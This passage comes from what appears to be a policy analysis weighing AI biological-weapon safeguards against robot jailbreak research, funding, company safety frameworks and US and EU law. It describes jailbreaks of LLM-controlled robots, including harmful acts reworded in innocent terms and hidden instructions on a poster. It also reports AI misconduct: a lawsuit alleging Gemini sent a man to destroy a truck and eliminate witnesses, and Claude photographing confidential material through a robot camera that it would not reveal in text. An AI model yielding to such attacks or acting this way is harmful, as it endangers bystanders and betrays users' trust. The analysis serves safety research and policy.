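Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 may be able to help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June, it had called the judgement about new weapons much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's description of the catastrophic risk that remained with safeguards in place also changed, from "very low but not negligible" in April to "low, but still not negligible"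 by September.

AI companies do much of this testing on their own products. They have reasons to make a model look safe and reasons to make it look powerful, so it is hard to tell which way their judgement might be biased. In an outside review of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR urged the company to run larger tests with people and to commission independent risk assessments.

### What happened when a group tried

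The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had a lot of money and thousands of followers, some with scientific training. In the early 1990s, it repeatedly released what it believed were deadly biological agents in and around Tokyo, but apparently made nobody seriously ill. In one case, it spread a vaccine strain of anthrax bacteria that could not cause the disease.

The cult's chemical programme got further. Its attacks with the nerve agent sarin, in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed about 20 people and injured thousands. The subway attack might have killed far more people if the sarin had been purer and the method of release less crude.

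In *Aum Shinrikyo*, which draws on interviews with former members of the cult, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, because most attempts fail but some succeed.

Aum's record supports the view that money and degrees are not enough to cause a catastrophe. But some of its failures came from a lack of knowledge, and it couldn't consult outside experts without risking exposure. A model that answered its members' questions would have removed part of that difficulty, though it would have done less to improve their laboratory work.

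### The sceptics' arguments

Many sceptics regard hands-on skill as the real barrier. The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that even government programmes struggled, because scientists learn much of the necessary skill from each other in the lab and can't get it from documents. OpenAI similarly regards learning laboratory work as one of the main bottlenecks for novices, and says that further laboratory trials could change its view of Astra.

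The results from Active Site fit this argument, but some hands-on skills may be easier to learn than sceptics assume. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult without a mentor, yet more than half of the people with only the internet managed it. The need for hands-on skill also matters less if the attacker is a disgruntled biology graduate who can already do the laboratory work and needs advice about one unfamiliar step. No published trial has measured how much a model would help such a person with a real laboratory project.

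Much of the dangerous information is also already public, but Zhang and colleagues still found a large benefit from models over the internet alone. However, on a long virology task where every participant received the key scientific paper, people with models did no better than people without them (53% and 58%, respectively). The models' main contribution may often be to find and explain the right source. That could still matter a great deal to an attacker, who would have to find the right paper without help from an expert.

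Sceptics also point out that very few people want to commit mass murder with a pathogen. This keeps the risk low, but models could increase the number of people capable of it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one person in 10 million would carry out such an attack if they could, and that 30,000 people have the ability. If the two traits are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.003. If models raised the number of capable people to 3 million, it would be 0.3. But the traits may be related. Somebody set on mass murder may lack the patience for months of failed experiments, or may find a gun or a truck much easier to use.

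Finally, written tests don't directly measure whether a model can help someone build a weapon, and the companies largely accept this. OpenAI may retire two of the four tests in the table because models are close to the top of what they can measure. Anthropic plans to drop a test in which models try to get around the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, because it doubts that a good score means the resulting DNA would work. Low scores were reassuring because a model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to be much use to a novice. High scores remove that reassurance without proving that a model is dangerous, so companies now rely more on expert judgement and precaution.

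### How likely, and how many deaths?

Anthropic wrote in 2025 that the risk cannot be quantified "in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics". It also thought nobody could confidently estimate the expected damage. Existing estimates come from asking people for their opinions.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong track records. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if models could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The experts thought that strong safeguards on models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders could together bring the chance back down to about 0.4%.

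Most of the experts did not expect models to reach that level until after 2030. The institute's own testing with SecureBio indicated that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025. If that result is taken at face value, the higher estimate applies now. That estimate covers all human-caused epidemics, so the part due to AI is at most the difference between the two figures, about 1.2 percentage points a year.

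Estimates for much larger death tolls are lower and further apart. In a 2022 tournament run by the same institute, participants estimated the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 0.8% among forecasters with strong track records and 3% among biosecurity experts. Spread evenly over the years, that is roughly 0.01% to 0.04% a year. The tournament took place before ChatGPT's release, and the question was not about attacks that use AI.

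A death toll is even harder to predict than an attack. Aum's biological attacks seem to have killed nobody, while an outbreak of a new contagious disease could kill millions. The toll would depend on which agent the attackers managed to make, how easily it spread, and how quickly governments responded.

Before the results of the Active Site trial came out, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the people with only the internet and 27% of those with models would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Forecasters have underestimated how soon models would get high test scores and overestimated how much those scores would translate into laboratory success. The 1.5% estimate depends on both kinds of judgement, so it could be much too high or much too low.

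## Why do some researchers want more work on robot misuse?

Some researchers want more work on robot misuse mostly because they expect capable robots to spread before anyone knows how to make them safe. They usually argue for work on robot safety as a whole, and few single out jailbreaks. A funder could accept their argument and still spend the money on better sensors or emergency brakes instead of on finding new ways to trick robots.

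### The Physical AI Safety Institute's case

The Physical AI Safety Institute organises its white paper around importance, neglectedness and tractability. Its case for importance begins with AI models' current need for people to do physical things for them. It cites a lawsuit over Google's Gemini, which allegedly sent a man to a storage unit at Miami International Airport to destroy a truck and eliminate the witnesses. He gave up waiting for the truck and went home. The institute argues that a capable robot would remove the need for a person, because it could gather the parts of a weapon, assemble them and leave the weapon in a crowded place by itself.

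The institute concedes that today's models could get people to act more easily than they could control a robot, so its argument depends on robots becoming much more dexterous. It takes this possibility seriously because investors are spending billions of dollars on developing such robots and robots in use will generate data for training better ones.

The white paper lists eight kinds of risk. Jailbreaking falls under only one, harmful goals that come from a malicious actor, which also includes hacking and retraining. The other seven include accidents, misaligned goals, emotional dependence and loss of privacy. The lawsuit isn't an example of jailbreaking either, since the model allegedly misled the user.

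The institute doubts that robot makers will do enough to prevent injuries just because customers avoid dangerous machines and victims can sue. It argues that chatbot companies have failed to prevent many harms, that a robot's software can change after someone buys it, and that it is unclear who would be liable. In the Oxford Martin School article, Fazl Barez adds that product liability and consumer protection laws are untested for robots of this kind. Barez expects market pressure to favour quick releases over careful engineering until regulators settle who is liable.

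The institute's view has some historical support. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a research organisation called Convergent Robotics, point to British factories in the 1830s, where many workers lost fingers or hands to machines before regulation caught up. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) cites a recent case in which a whistleblower sued Figure AI, a maker of humanoid robots, after warning that its robots could fracture a human skull. If the warning was accurate, commercial incentives were not enough to ensure safety in at least one company, although the lawsuit is itself a form of legal pressure.

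These incentives are probably strongest for accidents, which tend to hurt customers or their families and clearly point to a fault in the product. After a jailbreak, the victim may be a stranger, and the manufacturer can blame the attacker. A company might still fix a well-publicised jailbreak to avoid embarrassment, but it has less reason to look for unreported ones. The objection therefore weakens the case for charitable spending on preventing accidents more than on preventing deliberate misuse.

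### What the funding comparison counts

The institute's figure of $18.7 billion combines about $7.9 billion raised by companies that focus on robot foundation models and $10.8 billion raised by humanoid companies, as of mid-2026. It includes $1.23 billion for World Labs, which builds models of three-dimensional space for robotics and other uses. Leaving World Labs out would lower the total by only about 7%. A bigger problem is that the figure covers all the money these companies have raised, some of which may pay for safety work.

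On the other side of the comparison, the institute counts only "dedicated" funding for the safety of robot foundation models. It leaves out decades of research on classical robot safety, which it considers too narrow because most of it deals with well-defined problems such as keeping a factory robot from hitting people. That is reasonable if the question is who works on the models' decisions, but the older methods could still limit the damage from a bad decision.

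DARPA, the US military's research agency, also has a programme on ensuring that robots with foundation models behave as intended, and it lists jailbreaking among the problems. The sums are small. MeriTalk reported that researchers could receive up to $300,000 for a year-long study. Lindahl (2025) describes a DARPA award for early-career academics that funded research on safer decisions by embodied AI.

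According to Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, the US National Science Foundation gave $10.9 million to 11 projects on the safety of systems that learn. University of Pennsylvania roboticists took part in two of them. In one, researchers planned to test their methods on a four-legged robot in a search-and-rescue scenario.

Even if all $10.9 million had gone to robot safety, it would be only about 0.06% of $18.7 billion, so "rounds to zero" is a fair description of the ratio. But the ratio is little help in judging the value of additional safety work, which depends on how much people already spend on safety, regardless of investment in robots. The white paper doesn't estimate current safety spending.

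Effort can also be measured in people and papers, and by those measures the field looks small but not empty. In a call for papers for a workshop in November, Haon (2026), in *[CFP] CoRL 2026*, wrote that "almost nobody is working on" the safety of robot foundation models. One of the listed speakers leads work on robot safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, so at least one large company has people working on the problem. The survey by Liu, Guo and colleagues found 58 published attacks on robots and similar systems. Li and colleagues reviewed over 500 papers, many of them about ordinary vision and language models, and still call the safety problems unique to embodied AI "underexamined".

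### Are the methods ready?

The institute's case for tractability is that researchers can borrow methods from better-funded fields. It gives three examples:

- Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, have used their techniques to observe and steer vision-language-action models.
- Control engineers have long used reachability analysis to work out when a machine can no longer avoid an accident. They used to have to describe the relevant variables by hand, but researchers are extending the method to the internal representations that a model learns for itself.
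- Researchers have adapted a way of testing chatbots against written principles so that it covers questions about physical safety.

This is in some tension with the institute's claim that chatbot safety work won't protect robots. Both could be true, because a safeguard built for chatbots may fail on a robot even if the method behind it can be adapted. But if adapting the methods is easy, robot companies could do much of the work themselves, which would lower the value of outside funding.

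The institute also sets a modest standard for tractability, which is that researchers can identify useful directions and make progress on them. It expects well-chosen problems to give publishable results within a single research cycle. But a publishable result may not prevent any injuries. To compare this work with safeguards on weapons knowledge, a funder would need to know how much less often robots hurt people because of it. None of the three examples provides such a figure, and none is specifically a defence against jailbreaks.

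### Why a safe chatbot may not make a safe robot

A different argument appeared in the journal *Science Robotics* in April 2026. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond alignment*, develop the point about context from the RoboPAIR paper and argue that robots need safeguards that take account of it. A chatbot can refuse to give a bomb recipe no matter who asks, but a robot can't treat most movements this way. The senior author, George Pappas, gives the example of pouring hot water in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026). Pouring it into a mug is fine, but pouring it onto someone's hand is not. Barez, a co-author, points out that the tilt of the kettle and the flow of water may be identical in both cases. The difference can be written like this:

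chatbot: harm = f(text)

robot: harm = f(movement, scene)

The paper recommends giving robots clearer written rules, adding safety checks at several stages between the instruction and the movement, and training models on data about which actions are safe in which situations.

This contrast is overstated, though, because the danger of an answer about viruses also depends on who is asking and what else they know. That is one reason Anthropic exempts some trusted customers from its filters. A robot can at least observe its surroundings, whereas a chatbot can rarely check who is typing. Some chatbot training also seems to carry over to robots. In RoboJailBench, four general-purpose models refused more of the harmful robot instructions than Google's specialised robot planner did. But judging a still picture is easier than noticing a danger as it arises, such as a hand moving under the kettle.

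Some sceptics go further and regard robot safety as little more than language-model safety. The white paper's reply includes an experiment by Sharrock and colleagues in which the language model Claude steered a robot. Claude would refuse to reveal a user's secrets in text, but it was willing to photograph confidential material with the robot's camera and hand over the picture. This is only one demonstration, but it is a good example of a safeguard that depended on the form of the request.

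The online essay mentioned earlier, which argues that robots' decisions are unguarded, replies more generally that robots lack safeguards available in software. Software developers can try out an action in an exact copy of the system, hold it until a person approves, or undo it afterwards. For a robot, a simulator is only an approximation, there may be no time for approval when an object is falling, and nobody can undo an injury. Even stopping may be dangerous, since a drone that shuts off its motors falls and a robot arm may freeze while holding something hot. Ma and colleagues likewise argue that some security problems of embodied AI can't be reduced to those of language models or computer-controlled machinery.

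This is a good answer to the sceptics for robot safety in general, but it is less convincing for jailbreaks. When someone gets a planner to produce a harmful plan, the weakness is in the language model, and a better defence for chatbots may well help. It would help less with models that turn instructions straight into movements, which may have no refusal training to strengthen.

The argument from context also covers many cases that involve no jailbreak, such as a person who asks a robot for tea in good faith and can still get burned. In their 2024 paper, Robey and colleagues themselves asked whether automated jailbreaking programs such as RoboPAIR were necessary, because the robots complied with even very thinly disguised requests.

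Barez's preferred remedy is a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. These would work whether the model had been tricked or had made a mistake, and engineers can build them without jailbreak research.

### Neither catastrophic nor mundane

The same essay says it is not predicting that humanoids will end the world, and it treats a typical failure as one injury or one crash. But such harm is immediate and hard to reverse, and robots that share a model can all make the same mistake. According to the essay, robots get overlooked because people who work on global catastrophes find them too ordinary, while people who work on everyday harms find the problem too broad and too dependent on future capabilities.

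This may explain why the problem gets little attention, but it doesn't show how much attention it deserves. A problem that two groups of researchers both neglect can still be small. Comparing robot misuse with biological weapons would require at least rough estimates of how many robots there will be, how often they will hurt people and how badly. The essay doesn't provide these estimates.

One of the essay's arguments applies directly to jailbreaks. Someone giving CPR may break a patient's ribs, and the same force in other circumstances would be assault. A robot with a better camera still can't always tell these apart, because they differ in the person's purpose and in what would have happened otherwise. An attacker can exploit this by lying about the purpose, like the visitor who told the delivery robot that the fire exit was a film prop. The essay raises the possibility of giving robots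 a separate way to receive information about purpose and authorisation. That would help only if the robot could check the information, since an attacker could lie there too.

The essay also names findings that would weaken its case, such as evidence that the model's safety training holds up under attack in real use. Researchers can't get that evidence without attacking robots, so jailbreak research could help settle whether this larger programme of work is needed.

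### Risks beyond injury

Some researchers think a focus on injuries misses most of the problem. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, list 12 kinds of risk from robots under four headings:

| Type of risk | Examples |
|---|---|
| Physical | deliberate harm, accidents |
| Informational | loss of privacy, misinformation |
| Economic | lost jobs, inequality, concentrated power |
| Social | discrimination, unclear liability, unhealthy attachment to robots |

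Researchers who want more work on robot misuse list jailbreaking and feeding false signals to a robot's sensors among the ways to cause deliberate physical harm. Jailbreaking could also contribute to loss of privacy, since researchers have used simple prompts to get commercial robots to reveal confidential information. Job losses from robots, however, don't depend on jailbreaking.

Perlo and colleagues call these risks "critically understudied" and want much more safety research. Their suggestions include making hardware harder to hack and testing how groups of robots behave together. They think evaluations should measure resistance to jailbreaks, among other things. They acknowledge that people have studied robot safety for decades and that "embodied AI" is partly a marketing term.

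Perlo, Robey and Barez also worked on the *Science Robotics* paper, and the Physical AI Safety Institute drew on the taxonomy for its own list of risks. The agreement among these works therefore comes partly from a small group of people, and is weaker evidence than if separate groups had reached the same view.

Alt and colleagues think most existing work deals with robots that fail at a task or hurt someone directly, while the greatest risks are less immediate. They worry more about robots that alter their own hardware to remove safety mechanisms, or that build other robots without human help. They also worry that people will forget how to do the work that robots take over, and that a small group could stage a coup more easily if it no longer needed soldiers to cooperate. They describe these concerns as their current intuitions. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, the Coefficient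 Giving research note, raises similar concerns about robot armies and AI systems that no longer need people to maintain them.

If these concerns are right, the harm robots can do is not always bounded. But most of the concerns have little to do with jailbreaks. Leaders who control a robot army don't have to trick it, because they can have it trained to obey. Robots that refused unlawful orders might protect against a coup, but whoever controlled the training could remove that refusal. Jailbreaks matter more for two of the other dangers that Alt and colleagues mention: terrorist attacks with civilian drones, and automated laboratories that make hazardous compounds on command.

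### Could the work wait for better AI?

Alt and colleagues disagree with people who think little work is needed now because they expect very capable language models to solve robotics, including its safety problems. They argue that robotics is many problems rather than one, since physical tasks require many different abilities, and they expect people to use robots while the models are still acquiring those abilities. The Physical AI Safety Institute thinks robots with good manual skills could arrive before AI can do robotics research by itself. If so, people can't rely on AI to make those robots safe in time.

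Recent evidence makes that order of events less likely. *RobotWorld* (2026) tested whether general-purpose AI models that are useful on a computer can also operate robots. The models had many of the necessary skills but did not reliably combine them to finish a task. A robot might move its arm to the right place but lose the object on the way, or stop early because the model wrongly classified the task as complete. If models remain much better at research on a computer than at handling objects, AI may be able to help with robot safety before robots can do much harm.

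But AI can't remove every delay. Researchers still have to test safeguards on physical machines, which takes longer than running software. The institute also wants to train people who understand both robots and large models, and such people will be hard to find at short notice.

Delaying safety work is still less risky for robots than for dangerous knowledge. Anthropic and OpenAI already assume that their best models could help a novice make a known weapon, whereas the robots in published jailbreak tests could do little damage. Even someone who expects robots to become very dangerous later has a reason to put information-hazard safeguards first for now.

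### Does publishing attacks help attackers?

Convergent Robotics plans to attack the latest robot models on real hardware to find their weaknesses. An attacker could use the same findings, so a paper about robot jailbreaks is an information hazard in Bostrom's sense. Alt and colleagues discuss a related worry, that safety research could speed up the development of more capable robots, and propose to be selective about what they publish. To limit help to attackers, researchers could similarly report the type of weakness and how often the attack worked, but withhold the exact wording of the attack until the manufacturer had fixed the problem.

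Publishing the simplest attacks reveals little. The fixed phrases in the 2024 experiments usually worked, and anyone who had read about chatbot jailbreaks could have thought of something similar. Clever attacks that work on many robots are more dangerous to publish. The vulnerabilities they exploit could also be slow to fix. Alt and colleagues expect that reconfiguring robots in homes, hospitals and warehouses may require someone to visit them.

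Publishing attacks has already contributed to a defence. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) appeared about five months after the RoboPAIR paper and introduced RoboGuard. RoboGuard translates general safety rules into specific ones for the robot's current surroundings, then changes the robot's plan to follow them. Whether publishing an attack helps attackers more than defenders depends partly on how many vulnerable robots are in use. Few are in use now, so publishing attacks is relatively safe.

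### When do jailbreaks need research of their own?

The funding gap, the hot-water example, the worries about self-building robots and the argument that safety methods can be borrowed from other fields are reasons to work on robot safety, but they don't show that jailbreak research is the best way to do it. A funder persuaded by all of them could reasonably pay for better control systems, accident investigation or research on keeping humans in charge of automated factories.

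The case for jailbreak research in particular is that attackers look for weaknesses that ordinary users may never encounter. Suppose a household robot accepts one harmful instruction in 10,000. Someone who only asks it to do chores may never give it that instruction, but an attacker can search for it, use it repeatedly and share it. Tests with ordinary users would make the robot look much safer than it is, so somebody has to look for such weaknesses on purpose.

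Jailbreak research also deals with harms that physical safety systems don't prevent. A protected zone and a brake can stop a robot arm from hitting someone's face, but they won't stop a robot from filming someone in the shower, carrying away a crutch or parking in front of a fire exit, because those movements are slow and ordinary. Preventing these harms depends on the model's judgement, or on limits on the robot's functions and who can give it orders. Jailbreak tests show whether the model's judgement holds up when someone tries to get round it.

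The harms from robot jailbreaks are mostly limited in scale. Most arguments that robots could cause a catastrophe concern things other than jailbreaks, such as who owns the robots or what they are built to do. Drones and automated laboratories are the main exceptions, because a single jailbreak of either might hurt many people.

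## What do funders, AI companies and laws put first?

AI companies' safety policies and the new US state laws list mass-casualty weapons among the top risks and barely mention robots. Robot injuries are mostly left to manufacturers, product regulators and a few academic grants. Neither group clearly addresses the deliberate misuse of robots.

### What funders pay for

Coefficient Giving's robotics note is part of "Blind Spots", a series about parts of AI safety that the funder thinks lack attention. The note lists roughly two dozen questions. Most are about how fast robotics is advancing, what holds it back and which countries will lead. Eight are about threats and safety, including whether terrorists could control robots, whether automated laboratories could become dangerous, and how much damage a cyberattack on widely used robots could do. The note doesn't mention jailbreaks by name, although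 a jailbreak would be one way for a terrorist to take control of a robot.

Coefficient Giving says that good technical work on robotics exists and is growing, but that almost nobody is asking what that work implies for catastrophic risk, competition between countries, or how long AI systems will need people to maintain them. It is therefore looking for people to become "general managers" of the subject, who can apply through a special track of its career-development funding. Its note gives no budget or grant size, so it is evidence of interest but not of how much the funder would spend.

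A shortage of grantmakers may explain why the offer is aimed at people instead of projects. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance in the next several years, but that very few people can find and vet the projects. Because the post is meant to attract applicants, it may overstate the shortage. If the shortage is real, robot jailbreak research may compete with biosecurity more for grantmakers' time than for money, and a small, unfamiliar field takes a lot of time to assess.

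The Physical AI Safety Institute launched with a seed grant from BlueDot Impact, an organisation best known for its courses on AI safety. The launch announcement doesn't include the amount. The institute plans to run fellowships, workshops and online courses, so the grant mainly pays for bringing researchers into the field.

The clearest public figures for academic work are still the National Science Foundation's $10.9 million for 11 projects on systems that learn and DARPA's offer of up to $300,000 per study. Neither is a budget for jailbreak research, and there seems to be no public total for grants to study robot jailbreaks.

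Some grants for information-hazard safeguards are of a similar size. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients that shared more than $5 million, or roughly $450,000 each on average. The Forum is an industry body whose members include the largest AI companies. Its fund had invited proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content, but not on robots. Only part of the money went to biosecurity. The California Institute of Technology received a grant to detect protein-based biological threats, while Apollo Research received one to build monitors for AI agents that scheme against their users.

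These grants don't include what AI companies spend on their own filters, monitoring and testing. The companies probably spend much more than the grants provide, but they don't seem to publish a figure. Without one, nobody can calculate how many dollars go to information-hazard safeguards for each dollar spent on robot jailbreaks. The companies' policies give a better idea of their priorities.

### Which harms AI companies track

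The leading AI companies publish frameworks listing which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Anthropic's current framework is version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. OpenAI's entries come from its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, and Google DeepMind's come from its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

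| Company | Harms with a capability threshold | Place of robots |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Named as a field that AI research could speed up |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | No category |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misaligned AI | No category |

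Anthropic mentions robotics, alongside energy and weapons development, as a field where very fast progress could upset the global balance of power. The worry is that AI might design much better robots, not that someone might jailbreak one.

The companies choose these harms mainly by severity. Anthropic's policy covers "risks of the most severe potential harms from advanced AI", such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. Anthropic says it also cares about other risks but handles them elsewhere, for example in its rules for customers. A person who used Claude to make a robot attack someone would presumably break those rules but fall far below the thresholds.

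Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* analyses misaligned AI, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi found it odd that cyberattacks were not among the main threats, but acknowledged the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own. That is a very high bar, and an attack with a robot dog would certainly not meet it if an attack on a country's computer systems doesn't.

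OpenAI's 2025 framework has more explicit selection criteria. OpenAI tracks a capability if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, newly possible because of advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Robot jailbreaks fit several of these criteria. Researchers have shown that they work, anyone with a robot and a test room can measure them, and nobody can undo a serious injury. Whether the harm is newly possible is debatable, since the attacker could often do the same thing by hand. But OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and no robot in a published jailbreak test could have caused harm close to that scale.

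The thresholds affect what the companies work on. Anthropic promises to keep its defences against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as its first constitutional classifiers, and to keep looking for jailbreaks. In February 2026, it also set a goal of matching the combined ability of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting weaknesses, to find jailbreaks of these filters. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal in October, almost three months early. It had built an automated attacker and compared the attacker's findings with those from bounties on the biological filters between April and September.

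Work on biological jailbreaks therefore has a public target, a deadline and a standard that Anthropic has promised not to lower. None of Anthropic's four thresholds requires similar work on robots. An automated attacker built for biological filters might be adapted to robot planners if somebody decided that this was worth doing.

The policy could still cover robots, however. For AI that can automate top-level research, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that no user will become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. The recommendation isn't limited to particular weapons, so it would also apply to robots if a jailbroken fleet could kill thousands of people.

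### Google's separate tests for robots

Google DeepMind also builds models for robots, and it tests their safety outside its Frontier Safety Framework. In 2025, its researchers introduced ASIMOV, a set of tests for what they call semantic safety. This means recognizing that an action is harmful because of the objects and people involved, such as putting a plastic bowl on a hot stove, even if the robot avoids every collision.

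The researchers built the tests from hospital injury reports and pictures taken by robots. They also had models use this material to write "constitutions", lists of rules for robot behaviour. With the best constitution, a model agreed with human judgements 84.3% of the time, more often than with no constitution or one written by people. Google later added videos to the tests.

Injury reports are a sensible basis for setting a household robot's priorities, because they direct attention to things that often hurt people. The company's catastrophe framework does almost the opposite, starting from severe harms and identifying the capabilities a model would need to contribute to them. Neither method is likely to put robot jailbreaks first. The harm they could cause is too limited for the catastrophe framework, and they are missing from hospital records because they have hardly happened yet.

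The ASIMOV tests mainly check whether a model recognises danger, not whether it keeps refusing when somebody lies to it. In RoboJailBench, Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 refused most openly harmful instructions but often agreed to the same acts when researchers described them in innocent terms. Google knows about this weakness, since the ASIMOV researchers listed jailbreaking among the known problems of the models that now control robots.

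### Could a robot attack be a "catastrophic risk" in law?

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Its definition, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, has several parts that must all apply:

catastrophic risk = frontier model + (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage) + single incident + one of three kinds of conduct

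A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The first kind of conduct is giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is carrying out, without meaningful human supervision, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The third is escaping the control of the developer or user.

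The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, before legislators changed it to match California's. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

A robot attack could meet this definition, but it would have to be far worse than anything in the experiments. Suppose an attacker jailbreaks a group of heavy robots and drives them into a crowd, injuring 60 people. The second kind of conduct may not apply if the attacker stands nearby giving orders, because a human is then arguably supervising. It probably applies if the attacker instead leaves a printed code where the robots will read it and walks away. The robots might also count as having escaped their user's control, since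 their owner never wanted them to hurt anyone.

The words "single incident" matter a lot for robots. A thousand attacks that each injure one person would not reach the threshold, even though they would injure far more people than the attack on the crowd. The statutes don't define the term, so a court might see a single incident if one malicious software update caused all thousand injuries on the same morning.

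Many robot models would also be too small to be covered. Coefficient Giving's note cites Epoch AI research that found the largest models for handling objects use only about 1% as much computing power in training as leading models in other fields. At that ratio, a robot model would pass 10^26 operations only once the leading models passed 10^28. But the count includes the training of any earlier model that the developer has modified, so a company that turned its own frontier model into a robot model would be covered, while a start-up that trained a small model from scratch would not be, regardless of how many robots it sold.

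California's legislators left out smaller companies on purpose. In the law's introduction, they name hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as the main concerns, and say the state should avoid burdening companies behind the frontier. They add that those companies' models may become dangerous later, and that new legislation may then be needed. Every year, starting by January 1, 2027, the state's technology department must recommend any changes to the definition of a frontier model.

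The laws also have gaps on information hazards. They exclude the risk from information that is publicly available in much the same form outside an AI model. A developer might therefore argue that each fact in a dangerous answer was public, even if the danger came from how the model selected and explained the facts.

### When one injury is enough

A less noticed reporting rule in both laws could apply to robots much sooner. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which include loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. The rule has no minimum of 50 victims, so a single broken arm could be enough to require a report.

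Neither statute defines "loss of control". A robot that obeys a hidden instruction on a poster is no longer under its owner's control, but it is doing what somebody told it to. A developer could reasonably argue that this is misuse, not loss of control. If regulators counted it as loss of control, the developer would have 15 days to report any resulting injury in California and 72 hours in New York. It would have to alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours if it discovered that the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

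Members of the public can also report incidents. The two states will publish anonymous summaries, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. If the summaries included robot injuries, they might become the first official record of how often these happen. The reporting duty would still cover only robots that run on frontier models, and a developer may never hear about an injury caused by a robot that another company built with its model.

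The laws may also become a model for others. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended that future rules define catastrophic risk in line with California's definition. Anthropic's own scaling policy uses the term more narrowly, and the company addresses the legal definition in separate documents. An attack that killed 60 people would be a catastrophe under the law but would be far smaller than the harms Anthropic and OpenAI have in mind.

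### Europe's systemic risks

The EU's AI Act instead places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models if those models pose a "systemic risk", which roughly means harm that could spread widely through the many products that use the model. The Act sets no fixed number of victims. A July 2025 code of practice that helps companies comply lists four such risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

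Jailbreaking one robot would not fit any of the four risks. Taking over thousands of robots might count as a cyberattack if a model had helped the hackers, or as a loss of control if people could no longer direct the model or shut it down. Companies that sign the code must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public safety. A weakness that affected every robot running the same model seems a natural candidate because it spreads in the way the definition describes, but the code doesn't specifically require anyone to test for it.

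### What product law requires of robot makers

A robot is also a machine, and machines have had safety rules for much longer than AI models. The most important new one is the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027. Manufacturers must assess a machine's dangers before selling it, including dangers from easily predictable misuse. Where the risks call for it, the machine's control system must also withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks by third parties that would create a hazard.

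This comes closer than any of the AI rules to making somebody responsible for robot jailbreaks. It applies to a single dangerous machine and has no threshold for deaths or computing power. After years of published demonstrations, a manufacturer would have trouble claiming that a spoken or printed attack was unforeseeable.

It is less clear how much testing the regulation will lead to. The regulation requires an outside body to check certain safety components that learn and change their own behaviour. A language model that plans chores may not count as a safety component, and most models don't keep learning after installation. In many cases the manufacturer can probably do the assessment itself. The technical standards for these assessments were developed around physical hazards such as collisions and crushed fingers, and engineers have much less experience of testing whether a robot can be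 misled by false information.

It is also unclear whether "third parties" covers the abusers in the King's College London study. A violent partner who tells the household robot to take away someone's crutch may be its registered owner rather than an outsider attacking it. The manufacturer might still have to consider the abuse as predictable misuse, but the regulation defines misuse in terms of ordinary human behaviour, and regulators haven't yet shown whether that includes cruelty.

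Liability law also puts some pressure on robot makers after an injury. Under new EU rules for products sold from December 9, 2026, software counts as a product, and courts must consider cybersecurity when deciding whether a product is defective. An attacker's part in the harm doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim of a defective product. This weakens the earlier worry that robot makers will escape liability by blaming the attacker, at least in the EU. The victim still has to show that the robot was defective, which may require logs that only the manufacturer has.

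In the United States, manufacturers must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about defects that could create a substantial hazard. The agency can seek a recall, but it generally doesn't approve products before sale. A household robot that anyone could talk into hurting people might well qualify as defective, but regulators would normally find out only after somebody reported the problem.

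### Why the work is split this way

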